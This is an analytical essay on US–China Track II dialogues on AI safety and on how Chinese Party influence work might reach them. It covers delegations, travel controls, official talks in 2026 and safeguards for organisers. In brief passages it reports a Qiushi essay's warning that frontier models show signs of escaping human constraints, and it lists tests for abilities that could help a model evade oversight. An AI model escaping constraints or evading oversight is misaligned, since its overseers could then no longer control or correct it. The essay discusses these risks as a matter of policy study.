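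Fu's article for the Paris launch shows how personal conviction and national interest can coincide. She asked the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks. She also directly challenged Bengio's warning that releasing ever more powerful open-source models could be catastrophic, arguing that problems are easier to find in models that anyone can download and modify. Many of the leading developers of such models are in China.

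In the London statement, Yao and Zhang joined Bengio in declaring that current safeguards on open models are fragile, that the release of a model cannot be reversed, and that developers should delay releasing the most dangerous ones. Such delays would heavily affect Chinese companies. The statement would also place heavy demands on American companies with closed models, and signing it did not oblige anyone in Beijing to act. But a text written to serve Chinese industry would hardly have included the call for delays, so its inclusion is some of the best evidence that Yao and Zhang were giving their own scientific judgement.

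## AI security dialogues between policy institutes

Tsinghua University also hosts AI meetings where most participants work on foreign policy or military affairs, not computer science. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank that the university set up in November 2018, organises them. Its founding chair is Fu Ying, the former vice minister who later promoted CnAISDA. Fu has also been ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) lists the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance among those that commission its research.

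### The dialogue with Brookings

CISS's longest-running AI dialogue is with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, after which Brookings staff asked Fu about holding regular talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gives this account in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then led Brookings, with starting the dialogue.

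The two teams first met in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. They meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, have paid for the talks. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, has led the American team. Its other members have included Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, both former US officials, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution.

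The early rounds dealt with AI in weapons, covering how the systems identify targets, what data they learn from, and how armed forces can use them lawfully. The agenda has since moved closer to that of the scientists' dialogues. In Venice in October 2024, according to CISS (2024), the teams spent one session on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and another on disinformation. In Dubai a year later, they discussed how to rank AI risks and ran an exercise on AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS 2025). More than 40 people attended the February 2026 round in Munich. The subjects included loss of control, alignment, and nuclear and biological security, according to CISS (2026).

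Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, describes its confidentiality rules only in outline. The teams agreed at the start to keep the talks private and published nothing about them for a few years. He thinks privacy built trust, as did dinners and side conversations before the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* adds that discretion was also meant to help the two governments gain enough confidence to talk to each other directly. The organisers now publish agendas and some names, but not who argued what.

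Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos. Meserole especially valued those on how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that Chinese planners don't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems anyway, they have a reason to skip safeguards themselves, and vice versa. The memos showed each team that the other did understand. This could weaken the argument for rushing but not remove it, since a rival may know the risks and still hurry.

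Schneider's scenarios served a similar purpose. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at some in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed which dangers each feared most. This information is useful for reducing risk, but it would also interest an intelligence analyst.

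The main publication is a glossary, which first appeared in August 2024. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) says CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that the teams reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. According to Brookings, however, for the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", the teams compared definitions from their governments' documents and did not try to write shared ones. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) says the teams later proposed 20 terms related to AI risks and each side defined nine. The glossary can prevent misunderstandings by showing where the two sides use a word differently, but it does not limit what either military may build.

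### Who gets credit for the nuclear agreement

The organisers' biggest claim concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Brookings reported that both teams thought humans must control the final decision to use these weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima that November. Kahl mentioned the two agreements together at the January 2025 event and said the group was proud of the outcome. Forrest went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

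The dates are consistent with some influence, but other explanations are possible. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, credits the official US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024. Participants in other unofficial dialogues also claim some credit for official diplomacy. One told DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023 without Track II work. The principle agreed in Lima was also fairly easy to accept, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. An official's account of where the Lima wording came from would help settle the question.

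### The China–Europe meetings

In 2024 and 2025, CISS held four meetings with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Geneva-based organisation that mediates conflicts and has worked in China since 2008. The meetings focused on military AI, especially decision-support systems, which help commanders interpret information and choose what to do.

The second meeting took place online in May 2024. CISS (2024) lists China's National Defense University, which belongs to the PLA, among the participating institutions, along with Peking University, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It does not say whether the National Defense University's participants were serving officers. For the third meeting, held in Seoul that September, CISS (2024) names two participants from the university, both of whom had already left it.

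More than 30 scholars attended the fourth meeting, in Munich in February 2025. According to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the meeting added a session on AI safety, and the speakers included Xue Lan, who also takes part in the scientists' dialogues.

The April 2026 summary describes two scenarios. In one, military software mistakes a civilian ship for something else, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. In the other, an AI-enabled weapon on land has unintended effects, and participants must decide whether the fault lies with the system, its operators or the people overseeing the decision. Participants recommended starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and improving the exchange of information about incidents. They also wanted militaries to slow down AI-assisted decisions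 at critical stages so that people have time to think.

CISS and HD do not claim to have changed any government's policy. The summary reports consistent agreement only that the risks are urgent and that the dialogue should continue. It names no participants and states no confidentiality rule. CISS (2026) reported that participants at a fifth meeting, in February 2026, turned to the misuse of advanced AI by non-state groups and compared the risks of open and closed models.

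Several Chinese experts take part in both dialogues, including the two former National Defense University scholars, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling. In both 2025 and 2026, CISS held the European meeting in Munich immediately before the American one. Chinese participants who stay for both can compare what Europeans and Americans tell them, while the Europeans and Americans would have to arrange to share what they heard.

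### Who speaks for the Chinese side

The 2024 interim report names 17 members of the Chinese team for the Brookings dialogue. Nine hold posts at CISS, some of them non-resident. Most of the others are academics, in fields including international relations and military law. Only one, the head of a human-computer interaction laboratory, is clearly a technical researcher. Sun Chenghao, a member of the CISS team, co-wrote *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), which argues that AI Track II meetings generally include too few scientists and people from industry.

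Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, both retired senior colonels, can explain how officers think without committing the PLA to anything, although outsiders can't easily tell how current their knowledge is. At the January 2025 event, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Schneider replied that nobody there could speak directly for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies and that the group was still waiting for similar public statements from China.

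The list also includes Liu Chong, who directs the Institute of International Security at CICIR, a think tank of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). His membership shows that an MSS institute has a place on the team, but not that he attended any particular round, since Xiao says that not everyone in the Chinese pool of experts attends every time. CISS names nobody from CICIR in its notices of the second, third and fourth China–Europe meetings, but those notices do not give full lists. In May 2026, CICIR warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in the nuclear and biological fields, and called on China and the United States to lead the international response.

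CISS at least disclosed Liu's affiliation. The list's final line, "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", is more troubling. These members could be serving officials, company staff or academics who dislike publicity. The American participants may know who they are, but outside readers cannot judge whom they answer to.

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which conducts unofficial diplomacy and has close ties to the foreign ministry, runs another US–China AI dialogue, in which former diplomats play a larger part. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, in the Chinese delegation alongside Xue, the AI scientist Zeng Yi and a senior vice-president of Baidu. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary,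 led the American delegation. Xue and Zeng have also taken part in the scientists' dialogues.

### How the state supervises a delegation

Chinese public universities normally require staff to get permission before they travel abroad for work. An academic submits the invitation, itinerary, purpose and budget to the university's international office and Party organisation for review. Staff may get a briefing on secrecy and contact with foreigners before they leave, and often have to write a report when they return. Retired officers usually need permission from the military bodies that manage them, and CICIR staff answer to their own ministry.

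CISS's notices do not mention any of these steps, so it is unclear how closely anyone checked the delegations to Munich or Seoul, or whether members received agreed talking points. Xiao says the Chinese experts meet internally between rounds to discuss new military uses of AI, and these meetings could also produce a common position. American teams prepare too, and the group that went to Thailand in 2024 met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to see them again afterwards. The important difference is that an American professor can usually attend without the government's permission and criticise its policy on return.

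None of this supervision has to go through the UFWD, and the Regulations do not make it responsible for approving academic travel. Former vice ministers, retired colonels and MSS staff are almost certainly Party members, so they are not its targets, and meeting foreigners with no Chinese ties falls under foreign affairs or friendship work. Even for a professor outside the Party, permission to fly to Munich is separate from any united front record the university keeps.

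### The official talks of 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their governments held one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve. The next official meeting on AI came more than two years later.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive the talks, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the decision on 19 May (CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin until September. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then discussed both trade and AI in one meeting (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*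 (2026)). The Chinese commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

At the White House that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

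The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen later in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements. By early December, the two countries had an official dialogue and an agreement to warn each other, but no published rules for when or how to do so.

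### Expertise and authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, predicted that they would suffer from an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models often have little power over policy, and the officials with power often cannot evaluate the models. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and does not control whether they release a model. Bessent has the president's backing to manage the talks, but the Treasury has few staff for this work and does not usually have a major role in AI policy.

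In China, authority over AI is split among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the security ministries and the military. None of them specialises in evaluating the most advanced models. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads and where Fu is honorary dean, but the ministry can't give orders to the more powerful agencies. The commerce ministry has similar limits. The Asia Society therefore thinks the key question is which officials can explain the risks of AI to Xi. It names Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, among the people who matter most.

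Hass blames what went wrong in Geneva on poor preparation, which better diplomacy could fix. The Asia Society instead says the channel did not last because the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran it lacked the technical capacity or authority to govern advanced models. Both accounts may be right, but if the Asia Society's is, agreeing on an agenda beforehand will not be enough.

CISS fills only part of this gap. Its scholars have discussed AI with Americans for years and are well connected to the foreign ministry, but few of them test models and none can make commitments for a government agency. The official talks have also begun in a trade channel, so CISS's best contacts may not be the people running them.

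Xiao uses the Asia Society's phrase herself. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes emergency contact points between agencies, a regular technical working group and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The article appeared on 3 September, a few weeks before the presidents agreed on their alert system. The timing is little evidence that the article influenced the agreement, because Xiao had suggested similar measures in May and other experts had too.

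### Access to officials

Edelman says Track II is useful because officials have little time to develop ideas and can disown any that outsiders produce. This works only if someone takes the ideas back to government. Former officials are good at that, and one American in the Thailand series described debriefing old colleagues over a beer. The same person assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, since their arguments might reach Beijing faster in an intelligence report. That attitude makes sense for arguments the Americans want Beijing to hear, but not for unguarded remarks about American plans.

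The Chinese side can also use its access to pass messages. In her September article, Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which would mostly constrain Washington. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she says China has repeatedly shown that it is open to talks and asks Washington to change its mindset. These positions are close to Beijing's. But she also writes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks and has let the United States shape much of the discussion, which suggests that she does not only repeat official messages.

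Chinese participants have also disagreed with one another in public. At the January 2025 event, Lu Chuanying said current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe it is coming and that the debate in China is fierce. The exchange suggests the team had no prescribed position on the question. It is weaker evidence that its members can speak freely about more sensitive subjects, such as China's nuclear command system.

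Participants with official contacts make these meetings both more useful and easier to exploit. If a retired colonel who still talks to serving officers says that Chinese commanders worry about accidental escalation, he probably knows more than a professor with no military contacts, but he is also more likely to be passing on something the PLA wants Americans to believe. His listeners can check the remark against Chinese doctrine, equipment purchases and exercises before they rely on it.

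CISS and HD now recommend inviting defence and foreign policy officials to their meetings as observers. Officials would hear the arguments first-hand, but Chinese scholars would have to speak in front of people with power over their careers, and both governments would find it harder to disown what the group discussed. Briefing officials separately, as the Americans in the Thailand series did, avoids some of these problems.

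## How united front work could reach an AI safety dialogue

Party influence could enter an AI safety dialogue at six points, from the choice of the Chinese delegation to job offers or intelligence approaches after the meeting. Different bodies would act at different points, and the evidence is stronger for some points than for others. Chubb (2023), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, likewise describes China's political influence abroad as "a diverse set of risks".

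| Route | Bodies most likely to act | Evidence in AI dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Chinese participants | Employers' Party committees, ministries, local governments | Documented for travel approval, weak for the UFWD |
| Briefing and debriefing them | The same bodies, possibly the MSS | Plausible but undocumented |
| Cultivating foreign participants | Friendship bodies, the propaganda system | Plausible but undocumented |
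| Shaping a joint statement | The Chinese host institution or a ministry above it | Weak |
| Recruiting attendees | Local governments, talent-recruitment stations, the WRSA | Plausible but undocumented |
| Spotting intelligence targets and gathering technical knowledge | The MSS and military intelligence | Plausible but undocumented |

"Documented" means public evidence shows the practice affecting which AI experts can attend meetings abroad, or what happens at them. "Plausible but undocumented" means a body has the means and has done something similar elsewhere, but no public case involves an AI dialogue. "Weak" means the idea is possible but has little evidence behind it, or the evidence suggests the opposite.

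### Choosing and briefing the Chinese participants

Chinese officials increasingly decide which of the country's AI experts can accept invitations from foreign organisers. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discouraging executives at leading AI companies from visiting the United States and its allies unless they had to. RNZ (2025), which relayed the story, adds that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to that February's AI summit in Paris, though he may have had his own reasons. It also reports that the founder of another major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing.

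There was no formal ban at that stage. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued the warnings, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that the experts would reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, or that the United States would detain them as leverage in negotiations.

The controls have since become stricter. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Earlier that year, some top AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek had begun to need approval to travel abroad. Officials were now telling some people in the AI and chip industries that their spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that travel required permission but was not completely banned.

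State Council rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans for people who break technology-trade regulations and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders won't know how broadly officials interpret these rules until there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

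None of these reports mentions the UFWD. The closest united front precedent is the CPPCC, whose delegates the department selects, but no public evidence shows the department choosing anyone for an AI dialogue. Travel approval works mainly as a veto. It can keep a DeepSeek engineer at home without giving any instructions to the professor who does travel. It may still change the discussion, because the people who build the most advanced models are the hardest to bring. Xu and Sun were already complaining in 2024 that AI Track II meetings had too few scientists and industry participants, so travel controls explain at most part of the shortage.

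Briefing and debriefing are easier to infer. RNZ reports that executives who do travel must tell the authorities their plans beforehand and explain afterwards what they did and whom they met. Public universities often expect similar reports from their staff. Lin, the invented machine-learning professor in Beijing, would probably have to write a report after a dialogue in Venice, and officials could learn from it who attended and what they discussed. But nobody has published such a report from an AI dialogue, or talking points for one. Even if Lin had to report back, that would not determine what Lin says at the dialogue.

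The best precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control. The Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected the same imbalance in AI dialogues when they wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide that the American think tank IAPS published for organisers. They thought it might limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how others interpreted their words, but they did not consider it a reason to leave them out.

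### Cultivating foreigners and shaping a statement

Hughes, the invented British researcher with no Chinese ties, would fall mostly to friendship bodies and the propaganda system. Ohlberg notes that propaganda agencies also do their own liaison work to win over foreigners who will amplify China's messages.

The China Reform Forum's dealings with American scholars are the nearest precedent in policy research, but a case from Australian politics shows successful cultivation more clearly. Joske told Congress's China commission about Sam Dastyari, a senator who became a conduit for political donations from Huang Xiangmo, a billionaire with Party links. Huang persuaded Dastyari to contradict his own party's opposition to China's island-building in the South China Sea. Dastyari later testified that Huang may have been an "agent of influence". No comparable case involving a foreign AI safety researcher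 has come to light.

Chinese media appear to publicise foreign researchers whose views suit Beijing. In October 2026 Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, spoke at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) interviewed him for *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), which China Youth Daily's website reprinted. Miailhe praised the AI safety framework that China had issued that September, called the country's governance structure commendable, and said that many other countries knew too little about it.

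This is useful publicity for Beijing but poor evidence that anyone cultivated him. Miailhe also said that China's framework needed to go further, and he urged China and the United States to agree on limits and slow their race. He had worked on AI governance for years and had earlier founded a research group, The Future Society, at Harvard. He would probably have said much the same without an invitation. In Yu's staged model of co-optation, requests follow the visits and honours, so a request would be much better evidence than an interview, as would a critic going quiet after several trips to China.

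The evidence that the Party shapes joint statements is weaker still. The Chinese host institution, or a ministry above it, would be best placed to try. The nearest precedent is the promotion of "peaceful rise" through the China Reform Forum, but that was a slogan, and foreign participants did not have to sign it. The best evidence from the AI dialogues is the call to delay dangerous open models that Yao and Zhang signed in London, and it counts against Party influence on joint statements.

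However, published statements are a poor place to look for this kind of influence. If everybody has to agree on a text, one signatory can remove a sentence by refusing to sign, and the final version won't show it, though the drafts might. For example, if a proposal for international inspections appeared in a draft on the first day and disappeared after two Chinese signatories called their ministry, that would be reasonable evidence of influence, provided that no American company employee had also objected to it.

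### Recruitment and intelligence

A city government or a talent-recruitment station would be most likely to recruit attendees. The Association of Wenzhou PhDs USA, itself a recruitment station, is a good precedent. Glenn Tiffert, a historian of China at the Hoover Institution, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that the WRSA has supported both recruitment for talent programmes and "illicit technology transfer". The WRSA's own documents support the first claim. The second would need specific cases to support it before it had any bearing on the WRSA members at a dialogue.

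Recruiters would have little need to attend, because the scientists' dialogues publish the names of their signatories, who are mostly well known and easy to email. If a Suzhou official offered one of them a part-time post a month after a dialogue, the offer would usually be legal and might have nothing to do with the dialogue. It would be stronger evidence of a connection if the official mentioned something the scientist had said only in the meeting.

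The MSS and military intelligence would be the ones looking for sources. The China Reform Forum is again the closest precedent. Joske adds that China's intelligence agencies have set up units specifically to exploit united front networks, and warns that united front activity that looks harmless sometimes hides covert work. That is a reason to look carefully, but the warning applies to almost any meeting, so it can't show that a particular one is a cover.

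The firmest fact about the AI dialogues is that a researcher from CICIR, the MSS think tank, belongs to the Chinese team for the talks with Brookings. There is no public evidence that he or anyone else used the talks to assess Americans as possible sources.

Technical knowledge could leak without any spying. In *Topics for track IIs*, a second IAPS paper, Guest and Williams (2024) write that a participant might reveal what a country's systems can do, either to build trust or by accident while explaining which research a company is paying for. A rival that learned of a weakness in the AI running critical infrastructure, for instance, would know where to attack. They deliberately leave out the risk that attendance makes people easier targets for espionage, and ask others to study it.

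### How much a united front post should count

Researchers who worry about these routes often start by searching participants' biographies for united front posts. The calculation below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows why they learn so little from these searches.

Suppose 1,000 senior Chinese academics might be invited to AI dialogues, and 100 of them take direction from a Party body on what to say there. Suppose also that 60 per cent of those 100 hold a united front post, such as a CPPCC seat or a WRSA office, compared with 40 per cent of the other 900.

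| | Hold a post | Hold no post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take direction | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Do not take direction | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 people with a post, 60 take direction, or about 14 per cent. Finding a post on someone's CV should therefore raise the estimate from 10 to about 14 per cent, and finding none should lower it to about 7 per cent (40 out of 580).

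Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the same result. The odds before the search are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The post is 1.5 times as common among people who take direction as among those who do not (60 per cent divided by 40 per cent). Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of 14 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how common posts are among people who take no direction. If only 10 per cent of them held one, the post would raise the estimate to 40 per cent (60 out of 150). But Chinese universities cultivate their eminent scientists as a matter of policy and treat these posts as honours, so a high figure is more realistic. Counting how many of China's senior computer scientists hold posts would therefore be more useful than searching one participant's biography again.

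A united front post could be evidence against direction. Officials may mostly deliver messages through Party members, who are not targets of united front work. In that case, people who take direction might be less likely than their colleagues to hold a post. If 30 per cent of them held one, compared with 40 per cent of their colleagues, finding that someone held a post would lower the estimated chance that they take direction from 10 per cent to just under 8.

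Once officials have vetted and approved a professor for one post, they are more likely to offer another. Three posts are therefore not independent evidence, and do not justify multiplying the odds by 1.5 three times.

Moving the estimate from 10 per cent to 50 would take evidence nine times as common among people who take direction as among those who don't. These observations might come close:

- The participant or the organiser has hidden a payment from a Party or state body. Some people forget to fill in forms, so it matters whether they kept the money from colleagues who asked.
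- Several delegates use the same unusual wording, and it matches an instruction that nobody had published at the time. Phrases from Xi's speeches prove much less, because everyone in China can read them.
- A delegate accepts a proposal, consults someone outside the room, then rejects it and can't give a reason.
- An offer of paid consulting or a talent-programme post follows the meeting and draws on things said in private.
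- A participant turns out to have concealed an employer, particularly an intelligence agency.

A written instruction, or a credible account from a recipient, would be stronger evidence than any of these. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 per cent of academics who take direction repeat unpublished official wording, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises the estimated probability that an academic takes direction from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

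### Does the Party give the same warning at home?

Another possible sign would be Party outlets warning about AI catastrophe only in foreign languages, which anyone who reads Chinese could check. Such warnings would look like a message designed for foreigners. The Party has reason to produce such messages. Ohlberg quotes Xi telling a 2015 conference on Party schools that a country without a voice will "suffer being scolded". Xi presented this as a problem on the scale of foreign aggression and hunger, and said China had not yet solved it.

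The Party also publishes the warnings in Chinese. On 16 November 2026, its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan on how to respond to the problems of global AI governance. On 27 November, the journal's website republished the part that describes those problems as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). Both versions warn that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect during an "intelligence explosion", and that the result could even threaten human survival.

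jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also points out that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. They may not have in mind the specific idea of AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

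The essay is good evidence that extinction risk is an acceptable subject for Party officials, who are among the journal's main readers. Yao had also warned a Shanghai audience about the elimination of humanity in 2024, and in January 2026 People's Daily published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who signed the first three IDAIS statements. The headline of an interview with Miailhe in The Paper (澎湃新闻) cited a 20 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity. Together these are strong evidence that Chinese experts discuss these dangers with domestic audiences as well as with foreigners.

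It is less clear how well the essay reflects the leadership's intentions. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It is also an imperfect sample of what the Party says at home, because Qing Yuan bases the argument on a speech Xi gave to an international conference in July, and foreign analysts were discussing the essay within days.

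The warning also supports positions that Beijing already held. Qing Yuan reasons that no country can manage such risks alone, then criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. The essay calls for firm red lines, early warning and human control of AI, but also for giving industry room to experiment. It does not call for anyone to slow down. It recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust, but none of those projects would help control a system that had escaped its developers.

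If the Party warned foreigners about extinction while telling its own officials not to worry, that would be strong evidence that the warnings were meant only for foreigners. Matching warnings would be much weaker evidence that the Party believed them, because it could coordinate the same message for both audiences without believing it.

The proposed remedies are more informative than the warnings. The London statement, signed seven months before the essay, called for a legal agreement on when developers must test a model and delay its release. Qing Yuan proposes nothing similar. If Yao and Zhang had been presenting the Party's position, the statement would probably be closer to the journal's essay. The difference is only modest evidence of their independence, because officials might also let scientists ask for more than the government intends to do.

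What China does at home would be better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than another essay. China's September framework names loss of control as a risk, but this requires little of developers. Holding back a popular Chinese model because it failed a test for loss of control would be stronger evidence, since the regulator would be giving something up. It still would not show whether anyone had told Lin what to say in Venice.

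### Safeguards for organisers

Guest and colleagues published their guide in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting. They drew on the history of Pugwash, a 1975 conference about the hazards of genetic engineering, and handbooks for Track II diplomacy. They said they had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. One of them, Fynn Heide, co-founded the Safe AI Forum. They were mainly concerned that dialogues might lose credibility or spread technical know-how, but several of their recommendations also bear on Party influence.

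They advise organisers to take money only from sources that neither side sees as partisan. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom critics saw as biased towards communism. Neutral funding should not make anyone less candid, but it leaves organisers with fewer donors. Money from American foundations, which supports IDAIS, may also look partisan to a Chinese official deciding who can attend.

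The guide recommends the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for people to attend and speak freely. It also makes participants less accountable, and outsiders can't tell whether four delegates gave the same prepared answer. To detect scripted positions, organisers would have to keep their own notes, which could make everyone more cautious.

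Deciding whether to publish the attendee list is harder. Secrecy protects people who would face criticism for meeting a rival country's experts, but it stops others from gaining credit for attending and makes the event look less credible. Guest and colleagues suggest naming some participants and saying that the list is incomplete. CISS does this for its Brookings team, so the public can't check the affiliations of the members it leaves out. Guest and colleagues don't think organisers could, or should, hide attendance from governments.

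They also suggest considering a public summary after each meeting. It can show each country that the other's experts share its worries, which weakens the case for skipping safety measures. It may also make participants less candid, since people who know they will have to defend a text at home have a reason to bargain over its wording.

The guide favours inviting people who will look beyond official positions and who have good connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence. In China these two aims can conflict, because a professor who advises ministers has more to lose by departing from their line. With the invented numbers above, excluding everyone with a united front post would remove 420 of the 1,000 candidates, including 360 who take no direction, while 40 who do take direction would remain in the pool.

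Inviting people from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between China and the United States, but it also makes agreement harder to reach and may leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered. By the guide's count, India is the only one of the ten leading producers of AI research, apart from China and the United States, that is not a clear American ally.

The guide suggests Singapore or Switzerland as fairly neutral places to meet. This advice has become more useful since 2023, because Chinese officials have discouraged AI executives from travelling to the United States and its allies. Meeting in China would avoid the need for exit approval, but foreign participants might speak less freely there, and a Chinese host would control more of the arrangements.

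Guest and colleagues recommend a rule against sharing technical specifics, to limit leaks. Guest and Williams turn this into a list of safer subjects, including red lines, lessons from national regulation, ways of detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems, and tests for abilities that could help a model evade oversight. But researchers can't always explain a safety method without explaining how to build a better system. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it easier to control but also more useful. A strict rule may therefore leave the most knowledgeable participants with little to say, and they may stop coming.

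*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) instead compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find common ground, and sets aside subjects that are too sensitive. It recommends that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state groups, and that Track II meetings take up newer approaches to safety. This method should make it easier for Chinese participants to get permission to attend. But when both governments have already published similar views on a subject, it will be hard to tell a sincere opinion from a prepared one.

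Organisers could reduce the remaining risk by asking attendees to report any offers of private meetings or paid work they receive afterwards. This would help to reveal recruitment and intelligence approaches, and would do little to reduce candour during the meeting. Organisers would have to ask everyone, because if they asked only the Chinese participants and people of Chinese descent, some of those people would reasonably decide not to come back.
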